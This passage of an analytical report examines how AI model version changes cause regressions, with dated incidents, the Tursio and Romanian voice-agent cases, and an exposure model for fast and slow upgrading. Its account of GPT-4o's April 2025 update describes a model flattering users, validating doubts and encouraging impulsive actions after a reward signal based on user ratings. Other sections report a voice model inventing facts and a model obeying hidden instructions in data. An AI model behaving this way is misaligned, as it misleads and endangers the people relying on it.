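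*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), disputes the conclusion many readers drew from these results, that GPT-4 had become less capable. The first version of the study used only prime numbers. GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so the choice of numbers made the June snapshot look far worse. In the programming test, Chen and colleagues checked whether the code ran exactly as the model returned it, so extra text around the code could make a correct program count as a failure.

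Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the figures of 84% and 51% come from this revised test. It answers only part of the criticism, because they picked the composites at random and most are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that checked only for those three factors and called all the remaining numbers prime would score about 91%. Narayanan and Kapoor used composites with no factor below 30 and found that all four snapshots did equally badly.

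The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but not that it lost mathematical ability. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were improving. For an integrator, a change in behaviour can be as serious as a loss of ability. If a product runs the model's code automatically, explanatory text around the code can break the product.

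### Broken cases behind a better average

Suppose an integrator has 1,000 test cases. The new version passes 80 that the old one failed and fails 50 that the old one passed. The pass rate rises by 3 percentage points, but users may rely on the 50 cases that broke, whereas they have probably learned to avoid the 80 that didn't work before. If the integrator tested only 20 cases, chosen at random, it would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing all 50 that broke.

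Xu and Wu measured this effect for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 900 public test questions: 500 on graduate-level knowledge, 100 on olympiad mathematics and 300 on following detailed instructions. They put each question to each model 50 times, because a model can get the same question right once and wrong the next time. They changed only the model name between versions.

A question counted as improved or worsened only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test found the change unlikely to be due to chance. As a check, the analysis was repeated with the version labels shuffled 1,000 times, and it found no false changes.

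| Upgrade | Test | Change in average, points | Questions improved | Questions worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
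| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In every comparison, the new version did better on some questions and worse on others. In the six where the average rose, it did worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions. An integrator that looked only at the average would have accepted all six upgrades.

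How much a regression matters also depends on the product. On the instruction test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below it when the marking ignored small formatting differences. A program that needs the exact format would fail more often after the upgrade, though a person reading the answers might not notice a difference.

Asking each question only once would have given a poor picture of what had changed. Xu and Wu simulated this by drawing one answer per question from each model. Across the nine comparisons, these single answers picked up 87 of the 202 regressions. They also showed 88 apparent regressions that the full test did not confirm, eight of them on questions that had actually improved. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), Xu and Wu's study of smaller open models, single answers missed 42% of the questions that had really changed.

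These shares are probably too high for products with easier tasks. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests with many questions that the models got right only some of the time, and rejected several popular ones because the models' results were too uniform. They also summarise a comparison in which the data company Toloka ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 five times each on 711 enterprise workflows and found regressions on individual tasks. The problem therefore extends beyond exam questions, though its size in ordinary products is still unclear.

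### Prompts written for an older model

Xu and Wu kept their prompts the same, but an integrator can rewrite its prompts to suit the new model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tursio, a company whose software turns ordinary questions into database queries, had to do this after two forced migrations.

Tursio built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. In June 2024, OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut the model down. Tursio moved to a preview of GPT-4.5, but in April 2025 OpenAI gave only three months' notice that it would shut that model down too. Tursio then moved to GPT-4.1.

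With the old prompts, Tursio's software passed 100% of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5. Both newer models referred to database columns that didn't exist. GPT-4.1 often failed to sort results by date when a user asked for a trend "over time", and GPT-4.5 added messages that Tursio's software couldn't read. The old prompts had relied on GPT-4 inferring what was meant, but GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally.

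A fall of two percentage points can be serious in this kind of product because each search involves 33 model calls on average. If every call had an independent 2% chance of failing, about half of all searches would include at least one failure. This example is not an estimate of Tursio's losses, because its test results are not failure rates for individual calls.

After Tursio rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed all the tests. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. The first migration took "a couple of months", and Tripathi and colleagues say their new procedure reduces this to a couple of weeks. In the new procedure, developers run 110 test questions on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until everything passes, then run the older regression tests. The migration times are the company's own estimates for one product. The starting score of 100% favours the old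 model because Tursio had developed its prompts on it.

In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the term "model drifting" for the loss of performance when a prompt moves to another model, and they describe it as common and severe. Their method finds good prompts for the old and new models on a few sample tasks and learns how the two sets differ. It then makes similar changes to the integrator's other prompts.

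Other tests had more mixed results. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model helped another in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt it in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts among 11 models and found that accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), shortened prompts usually worked on other models, but one failed on all of them.

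The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Wang and colleagues compare the old prompt with one tuned for the new model. *Surrogate Fidelity* compares the borrowed prompt with the new model's starting point. A prompt can improve on that starting point and still do worse than a tuned one.

Verint's results are harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' claim. Casey and colleagues tried to adapt the Claude 3 Haiku prompt to Nova 2 Lite by hand and with two automatic tools, but none of the new prompts was clearly better than the original. Integrators therefore can't assume they need to rewrite everything. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* takes a plausible middle position, that the meaning of instructions carries over reliably but output formats often need adjusting. That fits Verint's trouble with XML and part of what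 went wrong at Tursio.

### The arguments for pinning and for early upgrading

A pinned version makes results easier to reproduce. When a customer complains about an answer, the developers can send the same request to the same snapshot. Mahmoudi and colleagues point out that with an alias, nobody can tie an earlier result to a particular version. Pinning also gives the integrator time to find what an upgrade would break and fix its prompts before customers are affected.

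Xu and Wu's figures also suggest that skipping a version can mean less disruption, which is another reason to wait. Moving straight from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol changed the results for 15.6% of knowledge questions. Going through GPT-5.5 would have changed 13.2% in the first step and 12.0% in the second. The direct move changed fewer results than the two steps combined because some changes cancel out. Going through GPT-5.5 would also have required the integrator to test twice.

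Integrators that wait also go without the new version's improvements. In six of Xu and Wu's nine comparisons, results improved on more questions than they worsened on, and Verint found several models that were better than the one it was using.

Waiting also makes the final move riskier. Anthropic has often given about 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and a first migration as slow as Tursio's would use all of it. An integrator that runs out of time has to choose between an untested model and an outage. One that starts testing when a successor comes out can stop if it finds a serious problem and try again later.

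Tursio moved early to GPT-4.5, a preview model, and soon had to migrate again, with less notice than before. A stable release avoids much of that risk.

The tests are strong evidence that an upgrade can break working cases even when the average improves. The evidence that newer models are better overall is less consistent, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 on two of the three tests. The evidence on how long a careful migration takes is thin because it comes mainly from Tursio.

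None of these studies shows that integrators wait because they fear regressions, and some of the developers in Kim's data had missed the notice. An integrator that does test can stay pinned to the old snapshot while it tests the new one and still upgrade promptly, by switching as soon as the results are good enough. With a procedure like Tursio's, that might take a couple of weeks.

### Faults that nobody has written a test for

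Verint's style check searches for phrases that earlier versions of the system used too often, such as "according to", so it can't detect new style problems. Casey and colleagues acknowledge this and leave those to the company's usual quality checks.

Tripathi and colleagues similarly say that regression tests "can only protect current workload". Their 110 questions go beyond that workload by including reworded requests and requests in which the user leaves something unstated. But all of them test whether the model can turn a question into a database query. If a new version also began to obey instructions hidden in a customer's data, the product could pass every test and still be unsafe.

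A few weeks of testing therefore protect an integrator mainly from problems it already knows to look for.

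## Dated incidents: which came first, the integration or the discovery

Integrators often first learn of a flaw that their tests don't cover from other people's complaints or a notice from the provider. Whether they learn of it in time depends on when their product began running the faulty version.

### Nine faults and their dates

The table gives five dates for each of nine faults. Most of the dates come from providers' notices, including OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which record changes to the models in ChatGPT. "First wide use" is the date from which many people or products were running the faulty version. If a provider changed a service already in use, this date is the day of the change.

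| Fault | Release | First wide use | First credible report | Provider's acknowledgement | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on GPT-4o | May 2024 | Mid-2024 | Unknown, but by 2 May 2025 | 2 May 2025 | ChatGPT: 13 February 2026. API: due 14 January 2027 |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | ChatGPT: 25 April 2025. Other products: unknown | By 26 April 2025 | By 26 April 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 |
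| Rise in flagged content from o4-mini | Less than a week before 6 June 2025 | Unknown | 6 June 2025 | 6 June 2025 | From 6 June 2025 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 | Early August 2025, cause unclear | By 9 September 2025 | 4–18 September 2025 |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 25 August 2025 | Unknown | 17 September 2025 | 2 September 2025 |
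| Faulty choice of words by Claude models | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Same day | Unknown | By 9 September 2025 | 4–12 September 2025 |
| Invented facts from `gpt-realtime-mini` | 15 December 2025 | 13 January 2026, through the alias | By 10 May 2026, unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Shortened thinking time in GPT-5.2 | 10 January 2026 | 10 January 2026 | Unknown | 4 February 2026 | 4 February 2026 |
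| Poor image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | Unknown | By 25 September 2026 | 25 September 2026 | 25 September 2026 |

In at least five of the nine cases, the provider changed a service that people were already using. In a typical case, OpenAI meant to shorten GPT-5.2's thinking time on two ChatGPT settings and accidentally shortened it on a third, which users choose for their hardest questions. OpenAI took 25 days to restore the old value. Users could not delay such a change, so they were using the faulty version before anyone could report the fault.

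Integrators could clearly choose when to adopt the version in only three cases: GPT-4o itself, `gpt-realtime-mini` and the GPT-6 models. These cases are the best evidence on whether slow upgrading protects a product.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A sycophantic model flatters its users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. OpenAI published two accounts of how one of its updates became sycophantic, both within days of the event.

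OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT every few months to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals" for qualities such as correctness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also gave the model more recent data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations.

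Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it alone. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the combination probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new signal from user ratings may have made the problem worse, since people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI called this an early assessment.

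The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of ChatGPT users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

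The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. On Saturday, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. On Sunday he called it "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour*.

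Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. OpenAI says this quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Discovery therefore took about two days, and the whole episode lasted about five. That was still long enough to reach many people, since 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI says that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

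The two-day figure is right only if the flattery started with the April update. eWeek traced it to the previous update, on 27 March. If it began then, discovery took about a month, and restoring the previous version would have left some of the flattery in place. OpenAI, which knows the most about the training, blames the April changes. Both accounts could be partly right if GPT-4o already flattered people somewhat and the April update made it much worse.

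The testers' doubts don't count towards discovery time as defined here, because nobody outside OpenAI could read about them. If OpenAI had published them with the update, integrators would have had a warning on the first day. But OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it proactively.

### Whether the update reached other companies' products

In April 2025, `gpt-4o` pointed to the August 2024 snapshot and only `chatgpt-4o-latest` followed the version in ChatGPT, according to a reply in *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*. Products that used `gpt-4o` or a dated snapshot almost certainly never ran the flattering update.

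Sources conflict on whether developers using `chatgpt-4o-latest` got the updated model at the same time as ChatGPT users. On the day of the update, Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the new model was available only in ChatGPT and not yet to developers. The Decoder wrote a day later that the alias "continues to point to the most recent ChatGPT model", which would mean that developers had it too.

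Neowin is more likely to be right about the first day, because its statement is specifically about this update, while The Decoder's may only describe how the alias normally works. OpenAI's release notes also suggest this. The March entry says the update was available in the API through `chatgpt-4o-latest`, but the April entry does not mention the API. Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, based on an announcement by OpenAI's developer account, that the March version reached developers on the day of its release.

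Even so, OpenAI could have moved the alias to the new version over the weekend, before it withdrew the update. Its two accounts cover only ChatGPT, so they don't show whether it did. At worst, a product on the alias ran the new version for about five days. But if eWeek is right about March, integrators on the alias had already been running a flattering version for a month, and the withdrawal did not help them.

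### Pinned names on faulty servers

In August and September 2025, three faults made Claude's answers worse, even for integrators who had pinned a snapshot. The models had not changed. The faults were in the systems Anthropic uses to run them, as its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains.

Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once. From 5 August, 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more there. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

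Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, causing Claude to occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for up to four days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

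To write each word, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token, and the server picks from the most probable ones. Anthropic's servers found those tokens with a fast, approximate method that returned completely wrong results for some combinations of settings, which led to faulty word choices. The underlying bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips.

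Anthropic's temporary fix for a related problem in December 2024 had accidentally hidden the bug. In late August 2025 Anthropic removed that fix because it believed it had solved the related problem properly, and the removal exposed the bug. The bug affected Haiku 3.5. Anthropic suspected that it also affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

Neither pinning nor staying on an older model protected against these faults, which also affected Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3, both older than Sonnet 4. The choice of host mattered much more. The second and third faults did not affect Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. The first sent at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock to the wrong servers, and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud.

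The first fault took a few days or five weeks to discover, depending on what counts as a credible report. Users complained about worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish those complaints from the usual mix of feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not at first connect the increase with that day's routine change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, described two of the three faults on 9 September, 35 days after the first fault began.

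Anthropic's tests had missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms.

An integrator would have had similar trouble. In mid-August, when 0.8% of requests went to a wrong server, a run of 110 test questions would have had about a 59% chance of including at least one misrouted request (1 − 0.992¹¹⁰). A single poor answer out of 110 would have looked like ordinary variation. In the worst hour, about 18 of the 110 would have been misrouted, which is much easier to notice. But a company that runs its tests only when it upgrades would have had no reason to run them that day.

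The status notice described the first fault as resolved on 4 September. According to the later report, Anthropic began rolling out the fix that day but did not finish until 16 September on its own platform and Google Cloud, and 18 September on Bedrock. Integrators therefore can't always assume a fault ended for every customer on the date in a provider's first notice.

### Romanian and Portuguese on `gpt-realtime-mini`

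The clearest case of an integrator finding a flaw before upgrading is a company that sells telephone agents in Romania. It had chosen the October 2025 snapshot of OpenAI's small voice model after what it describes as thousands of hours of testing. OpenAI planned to shut down that snapshot on 23 July 2026 and recommended replacing it with the alias `gpt-realtime-mini`, which by then pointed to the December snapshot.

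The company compared the newer version with the October snapshot and reported the results on OpenAI's forum, in *Realtime regression in non-English production voice agents*. It found that the newer version spoke worse Romanian and, more seriously, invented facts about the company's clients. In one test, the newer version told a patient that a clinic had a neurology department, though the information it had been given listed none. The company says the October snapshot did not make this kind of mistake in similar calls.

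The first reply in *Realtime regression in non-English production voice agents* dates from 10 May 2026, 146 days after OpenAI released the December snapshot and 117 days after it moved the alias. By then, products on the alias were already running the new version, but the Romanian company was still on the old one and could warn its clients or look for another model.

One of those products handled calls in Portuguese. Its developer complained in the same thread that the model lost track of conversations and understood callers poorly, but had not yet tried the October snapshot. The complaint is therefore evidence that the model was weak in Portuguese, not that it had got worse. Another post in the thread says the alias was getting "worse and worse" and had begun to make mistakes with appointments. A fixed snapshot should not deteriorate, so the cause may have been a change on OpenAI's servers,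 a change in the calls or more experience of the model's faults.

By contrast, *New Audio Model Snapshots in the Realtime-API*, a forum announcement of OpenAI's own results, said that the December snapshot was 22% better at following instructions and 13% better at calling functions. The conflicting claims could both be true, since a better average can hide worse results on particular tasks. The announcement also listed languages in which OpenAI's new speech recognition and text-to-speech models had improved, but the list did not include Romanian or Portuguese and did not cover `gpt-realtime-mini`.

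The Romanian company offered to share transcripts and recordings but did not post them. Nobody in the thread established a cause. The company may have fitted its instructions so closely to the October snapshot that any other version would have done worse. Its report is credible as an account of one product, but it doesn't show that the new model was worse in all languages other than English.

A second company had a similar experience with the full-size voice model. In *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*, the maker of a voice-controlled planning tool says the August 2025 snapshot carried out 98% to 100% of its test commands correctly, compared with about 75% for version 1.5 and no more than 20% for version 2. These figures also come from the company itself, which had built its product around the older model.

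A pinned version gave the Romanian company time to find the flaw before the shutdown date, but the company had no easy replacement. Other users suggested `gpt-realtime-2`, but the company said it cost about three times as much and would make its service too expensive for the local market. OpenAI released another small model, GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, on 6 July, only 17 days before the October snapshot was due to end. It is unclear whether that model solved the problem or what the company did in July.

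### Emotional reliance on GPT-4o

Some flaws show up only after people have used a product for a long time. For example, a user may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, relying on it for comfort or advice and withdrawing from other people. A few days of testing are unlikely to reveal this, because each answer can look kind and reasonable on its own.

Demirer and colleagues found that many companies on Azure adopted GPT-4o soon after OpenAI released it in May 2024. In its 2 May 2025 account of the flattering update, OpenAI listed "emotional over-reliance" among the safety concerns the update raised, and said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year before. By then, integrators had been building products on GPT-4o for almost a year.

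The discovery came no later than that date. OpenAI said it was already researching emotional reliance but had not included it in its pre-release checks. Some users or researchers had probably described the problem even earlier. However, a general concern about reliance is weaker than evidence that a particular version causes it.

Later events give other possible dates. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says that a New York Times article about people sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers prompted its review of sycophancy. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to discourage language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. If that counts as the first clear recognition, it came about 17 months after release.

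The starting date is also uncertain, because GPT-4o in ChatGPT changed several times in its first year and a later update may have introduced the flaw. If the count starts at the April 2025 update and ends at OpenAI's 2 May account, discovery took about a week. The plausible range is therefore a week to 17 months.

It's also unclear how much this flaw affected other companies' products. Users are unlikely to become attached to a program that uses GPT-4o to sort invoices, but they might become attached to a companion app even if it runs on a different model. An integrator that offered personal conversations had good reason to worry, though its own instructions to the model and the design of its app also affected the risk.

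In October 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress and began sending sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations to that model. This did not remove the flaw for those integrators, because a GPT-4o snapshot called directly did not include the protection.

### The flaws that are missing from the list

The time from release to the first dated public report or acknowledgement sets an upper limit on how long each of the nine faults took to discover. The limits range from two days for the flattery to almost a year for emotional reliance, and the median is 23 days, for the stray characters in Claude's answers. Much of the heavy traffic on OpenRouter and Vercel moved to new models within days or weeks, so many of those users would have been running a new version before the public learned of a flaw like these.

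Nine cases chosen because their dates are known can't show how long discovery usually takes. Three came from the same investigation at Anthropic. More importantly, the list can only include flaws that somebody has found.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model has 20 flaws. Users find ten in the first week, five more within six months, and the last five after more than a year. Six months after release, a list of known flaws has 15 entries, and two-thirds of them were found in the first week, compared with half of all 20 flaws. If journalists cover every flaw found in the first week but only one in five of those found later, their list has 11 entries, and 91% of them were found in the first week.

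Including recent versions makes this worse, as it did in the comparison of snapshot lifetimes. A model released two months ago can't yet have a listed flaw that took six months to find, so discovery will seem to have become faster even if it hasn't.

Some kinds of fault also get more publicity than others. Flattery was easy to notice, and people enjoyed posting strange examples of it. Anthropic said it published more technical detail than usual about the August faults because of their scope and complexity. Smaller faults may get only a line in a changelog, or no notice at all. OpenAI's own automatic monitoring found the o4-mini fault within a week, so the public learned of the problem and the withdrawal at the same time.

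Discovery also takes longer when fewer people use a version. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT when the flattering update arrived, while few developers were likely to compare two versions of a small voice model in Romanian. A short discovery time for a popular chatbot is therefore weak evidence of how quickly flaws in a specialised product will be found. Integrators that wait also benefit from the people who don't. If every integrator waited a month before adopting a new version, some flaws that are now found in a few days would take more than a month to find.

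One way to estimate how many flaws the public lists leave out is to have two teams look for flaws independently. If the first finds 20, the second finds 15 and six are the same, the estimated total is 50 (20 × 15 ÷ 6). Together the teams have found 29, which leaves about 21 that neither has noticed. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but both teams will find the obvious ones, so the real number left is probably higher.

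Another way is to retest old snapshots whenever somebody reports a new flaw. The results would show which version first had the flaw, and so how long it went unnoticed. For emotional reliance, that could narrow the current range, which runs from a week to 17 months, but only for versions that researchers can still run. They can no longer run the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released only in ChatGPT, and they will lose access to the dated snapshots in January 2027.

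## A simple calculation of exposure under fast and slow upgrading

Nobody has measured how fast integrators leave a version once they learn of a flaw, so exposure can't be calculated directly from the records. A simple calculation can still show how exposure depends on how fast integrators adopt a version, how fast they leave it and how long the flaw takes to discover. The numbers below are assumptions for illustration, not estimates.

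### The model

Suppose a provider releases a new version on day 0 with a flaw that the old version doesn't have. Products move to it gradually. After t days, the share of use on the new version is

A(t) = 1 − exp(−t/a)

where *a* is the average upgrade lag in days. With a = 7, half of all use has moved after 5 days and 99% after 30. With a = 90, half has moved after 62 days, and only 28% after 30.

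On day T someone finds the flaw, and the provider releases a sound replacement the same day. No product adopts the flawed version after that, and products still on the old version go straight to the replacement. Products already on the flawed version leave it gradually, after *b* more days on average.

If everyone had moved on day 0, exposure before discovery would be T share-days. Late arrivals reduce it by a·A(T), which leaves T − a·A(T). On the day of discovery, a share A(T) of all use is on the flawed version and stays there for another b days on average, which adds b·A(T). The total is therefore

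exposure = T + (b − a)·A(T)

The table gives the results in share-days for a flaw found on day 30.

| Average lag in (a) | Average lag out (b) | Before discovery | After discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days | 23.1 | 6.9 | 30.0 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 4.5 | 25.5 | 30.0 |
| 90 days | 7 days | 4.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 7 days | 90 days | 23.1 | 88.8 | 111.9 |

### Why equal lags cancel out

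When a and b are equal, the last term of the formula is zero and exposure is always T. In a slow market, adopting the version late reduces exposure before the discovery by a·A(T) share-days, and leaving it late adds the same amount afterward.

That shift can still matter, because once a flaw is public, an integrator can warn users, add a filter or turn off the affected feature. But if the flaw lets outsiders misuse the product, exposure after discovery may be more dangerous than exposure before it, because those outsiders can also read about the flaw.

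The exact match depends on the shape of the curve. With an average lag of 90 days, some products still upgrade in the first week. If every product waited exactly 90 days, none would be on the flawed version by day 30 and exposure would be zero. A fixed waiting period therefore protects an integrator from early flaws better than upgrading at no set time.

Slow entry also helps less when discovery takes longer, because more of the slow products have arrived by then.

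| Flaw found on day | Equal lags | In slowly, out quickly (90, 7) | In quickly, out slowly (7, 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 23 |
| 30 | 30 | 6.5 | 112 |
| 110 | 110 | 51 | 193 |
| 365 | 365 | 283 | 448 |

Adopting new versions slowly and leaving flawed ones quickly removes about 90% of the exposure to a flaw found after two days, but only 22% of the exposure to one found after a year.

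### Aliases, pins and staged releases

All products on an alias change versions together whenever the provider moves the alias. If the provider moved it 29 days after a version's release, as with `gpt-realtime-mini`, and a flaw was found on day 30, products would have run the flawed version for one day. If the provider then immediately pointed the alias back to the old snapshot, exposure would be one share-day. If it took another 29 days to move the alias to the replacement, exposure would again be 30 share-days.

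Pinning a snapshot makes both the best and the worst rows of the table possible. An integrator that tests a new snapshot for weeks, follows reports about it and keeps the old one ready can adopt it late and drop it quickly. One that builds a product on the newest snapshot and then forgets about it adopts it on the first day and keeps it until retirement, which would be 491 days for the August 2025 GPT-5 snapshot.

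In a staged release, an integrator or provider first sends a small part of the traffic to the new version. If 5% of use runs on it for 30 days, exposure before discovery is 1.5 share-days. Whoever runs the trial can end it immediately.

### When use reveals the flaw

The calculation so far assumes that someone discovers the flaw on day 30, however many people use the version. This is reasonable for one small integrator, whose own traffic has little effect on the discovery date. It is less plausible for the whole market, because people find many flaws by using the product.

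Suppose instead that each share-day of use has the same small chance k of revealing the flaw. The chance that the flaw is still hidden after U share-days is exp(−kU), whether those share-days accumulate over a month or a year. Expected use before discovery is therefore 1/k share-days, so if everyone adopts more slowly, discovery comes later but average exposure before discovery stays the same.

To compare this with the first model, suppose the flaw is discovered after exactly 23.1 share-days of use, which the fast market reaches on day 30 and the slow market on day 73.

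| Lags (in, out) | Total if found on day 30 | Total if found through use |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 90, 90 | 30.0 | 73.2 |
| 90, 7 | 6.5 | 27.0 |
| 7, 90 | 111.9 | 111.9 |

Equal lags no longer give equal exposure. A market that is slow in both directions has more than twice the exposure of a fast one. The advantage of entering slowly and leaving quickly also nearly disappears. A small integrator that does this while everyone else upgrades within about a week has an exposure of 6.5 days, but if the whole market does it, exposure is 27 days.

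Slower adoption can still reduce exposure in two ways. First, some testing, such as a research group's study of the model, doesn't depend on how many people use the version, so it may find the flaw on day 30 even if hardly anyone has adopted it. Second, slow adoption limits use while the provider prepares a repair. If the repair took 14 days and no product switched versions during that time, the fast market would add 13.8 share-days of exposure and the slow one 7.8.

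How much a staged release helps depends heavily on how the flaw is discovered. If finding the flaw takes 23.1 share-days on average, a trial with 5% of use for 30 days has only about a 6% chance of revealing it. The trial is much more likely to reveal a flaw if it appears in one request in a hundred, or if somebody reads the answers closely, which raises k.

Economists have studied the same question for AI as a whole. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and concludes that adoption should be gradual. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares "lab learning", which doesn't depend on adoption, with learning by doing, where only real use can reveal the harm.

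Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a regulator chooses how widely to allow the technology. If it is harmful, wider adoption makes it more likely that the harm shows up before the second period. For example, suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harmful technology would do damage of 3, and the regulator believes there is a 40% chance of harm. The first period then has an expected loss of 0.2 (1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2). But afterward the regulator knows whether the technology is safe, and can continue only if it is. If the second period counts for 90% as much as the first, that option is worth 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6 × 1), which is more than the expected loss, so adopting is worthwhile.

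In this example, adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 49%, compared with 33% if the regulator could learn nothing. The threshold formula printed in Gans's 2024 version gives a limit of 90%, which contradicts the paper's own payoff equation. The formula appears to have a sign error in the denominator. The general argument still holds after the correction, but it supports fast adoption over a narrower range of harm probabilities.

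The result also depends on whether adoption can be reversed. Gans finds that when it can't, a regulator who expects the technology to be beneficial should start more cautiously. A very long exit lag, as in the case with lags of 7 and 90 days, makes adopting a model version nearly irreversible. Fast entry is much easier to justify for an integrator that can return to the old snapshot the same day.

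### Which measured lags could stand for a and b

Fradkin finds that use of new models on OpenRouter settles within a few weeks, which fits an average lag of one or two weeks for the traffic that moves. Langfuse's customers appear to move much more slowly. GPT-5 made up 8% of their use of full-size OpenAI models in September 2025, when it had been out for an average of 39 days. On the curve used in this calculation, that share would mean an average lag of about 470 days.

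Neither group fits the curve well, because the curve assumes that everyone eventually moves. Some developers may prefer the old version and stay on it. If only 60% of use ever moves to a version, every exposure figure in the first table falls to 60% of its value, and the other 40% remains exposed to any flaws in the old version.

No study has measured b directly. The nearest evidence is Kim's record of how long developers took to replace a model after it had shut down. If those delays follow an exponential curve, the shares of late migrations made within a week, a month and three months imply average lags of about 74, 95 and 114 days, respectively. A lag of 90 days is therefore a reasonable value to use for the slow case.

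However, these developers were responding to a shutdown. Developers have less reason to act on a flaw that leaves the product running, which suggests a longer lag, though a frightening news story might shorten it.

When the provider makes the repair, b can be very short, as when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in about a day.

The value of a from OpenRouter and the value of b from Kim describe different groups, so it would be a mistake to combine them for the whole market. Doing so would give 112 share-days, the worst row of the table. Integrators with the routing software and tests to adopt a version within days can probably leave it within days too. The dangerous combination of adopting quickly and leaving slowly is more likely in a new product that starts on the latest snapshot and then gets little maintenance.

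### How long to wait before applying a patch

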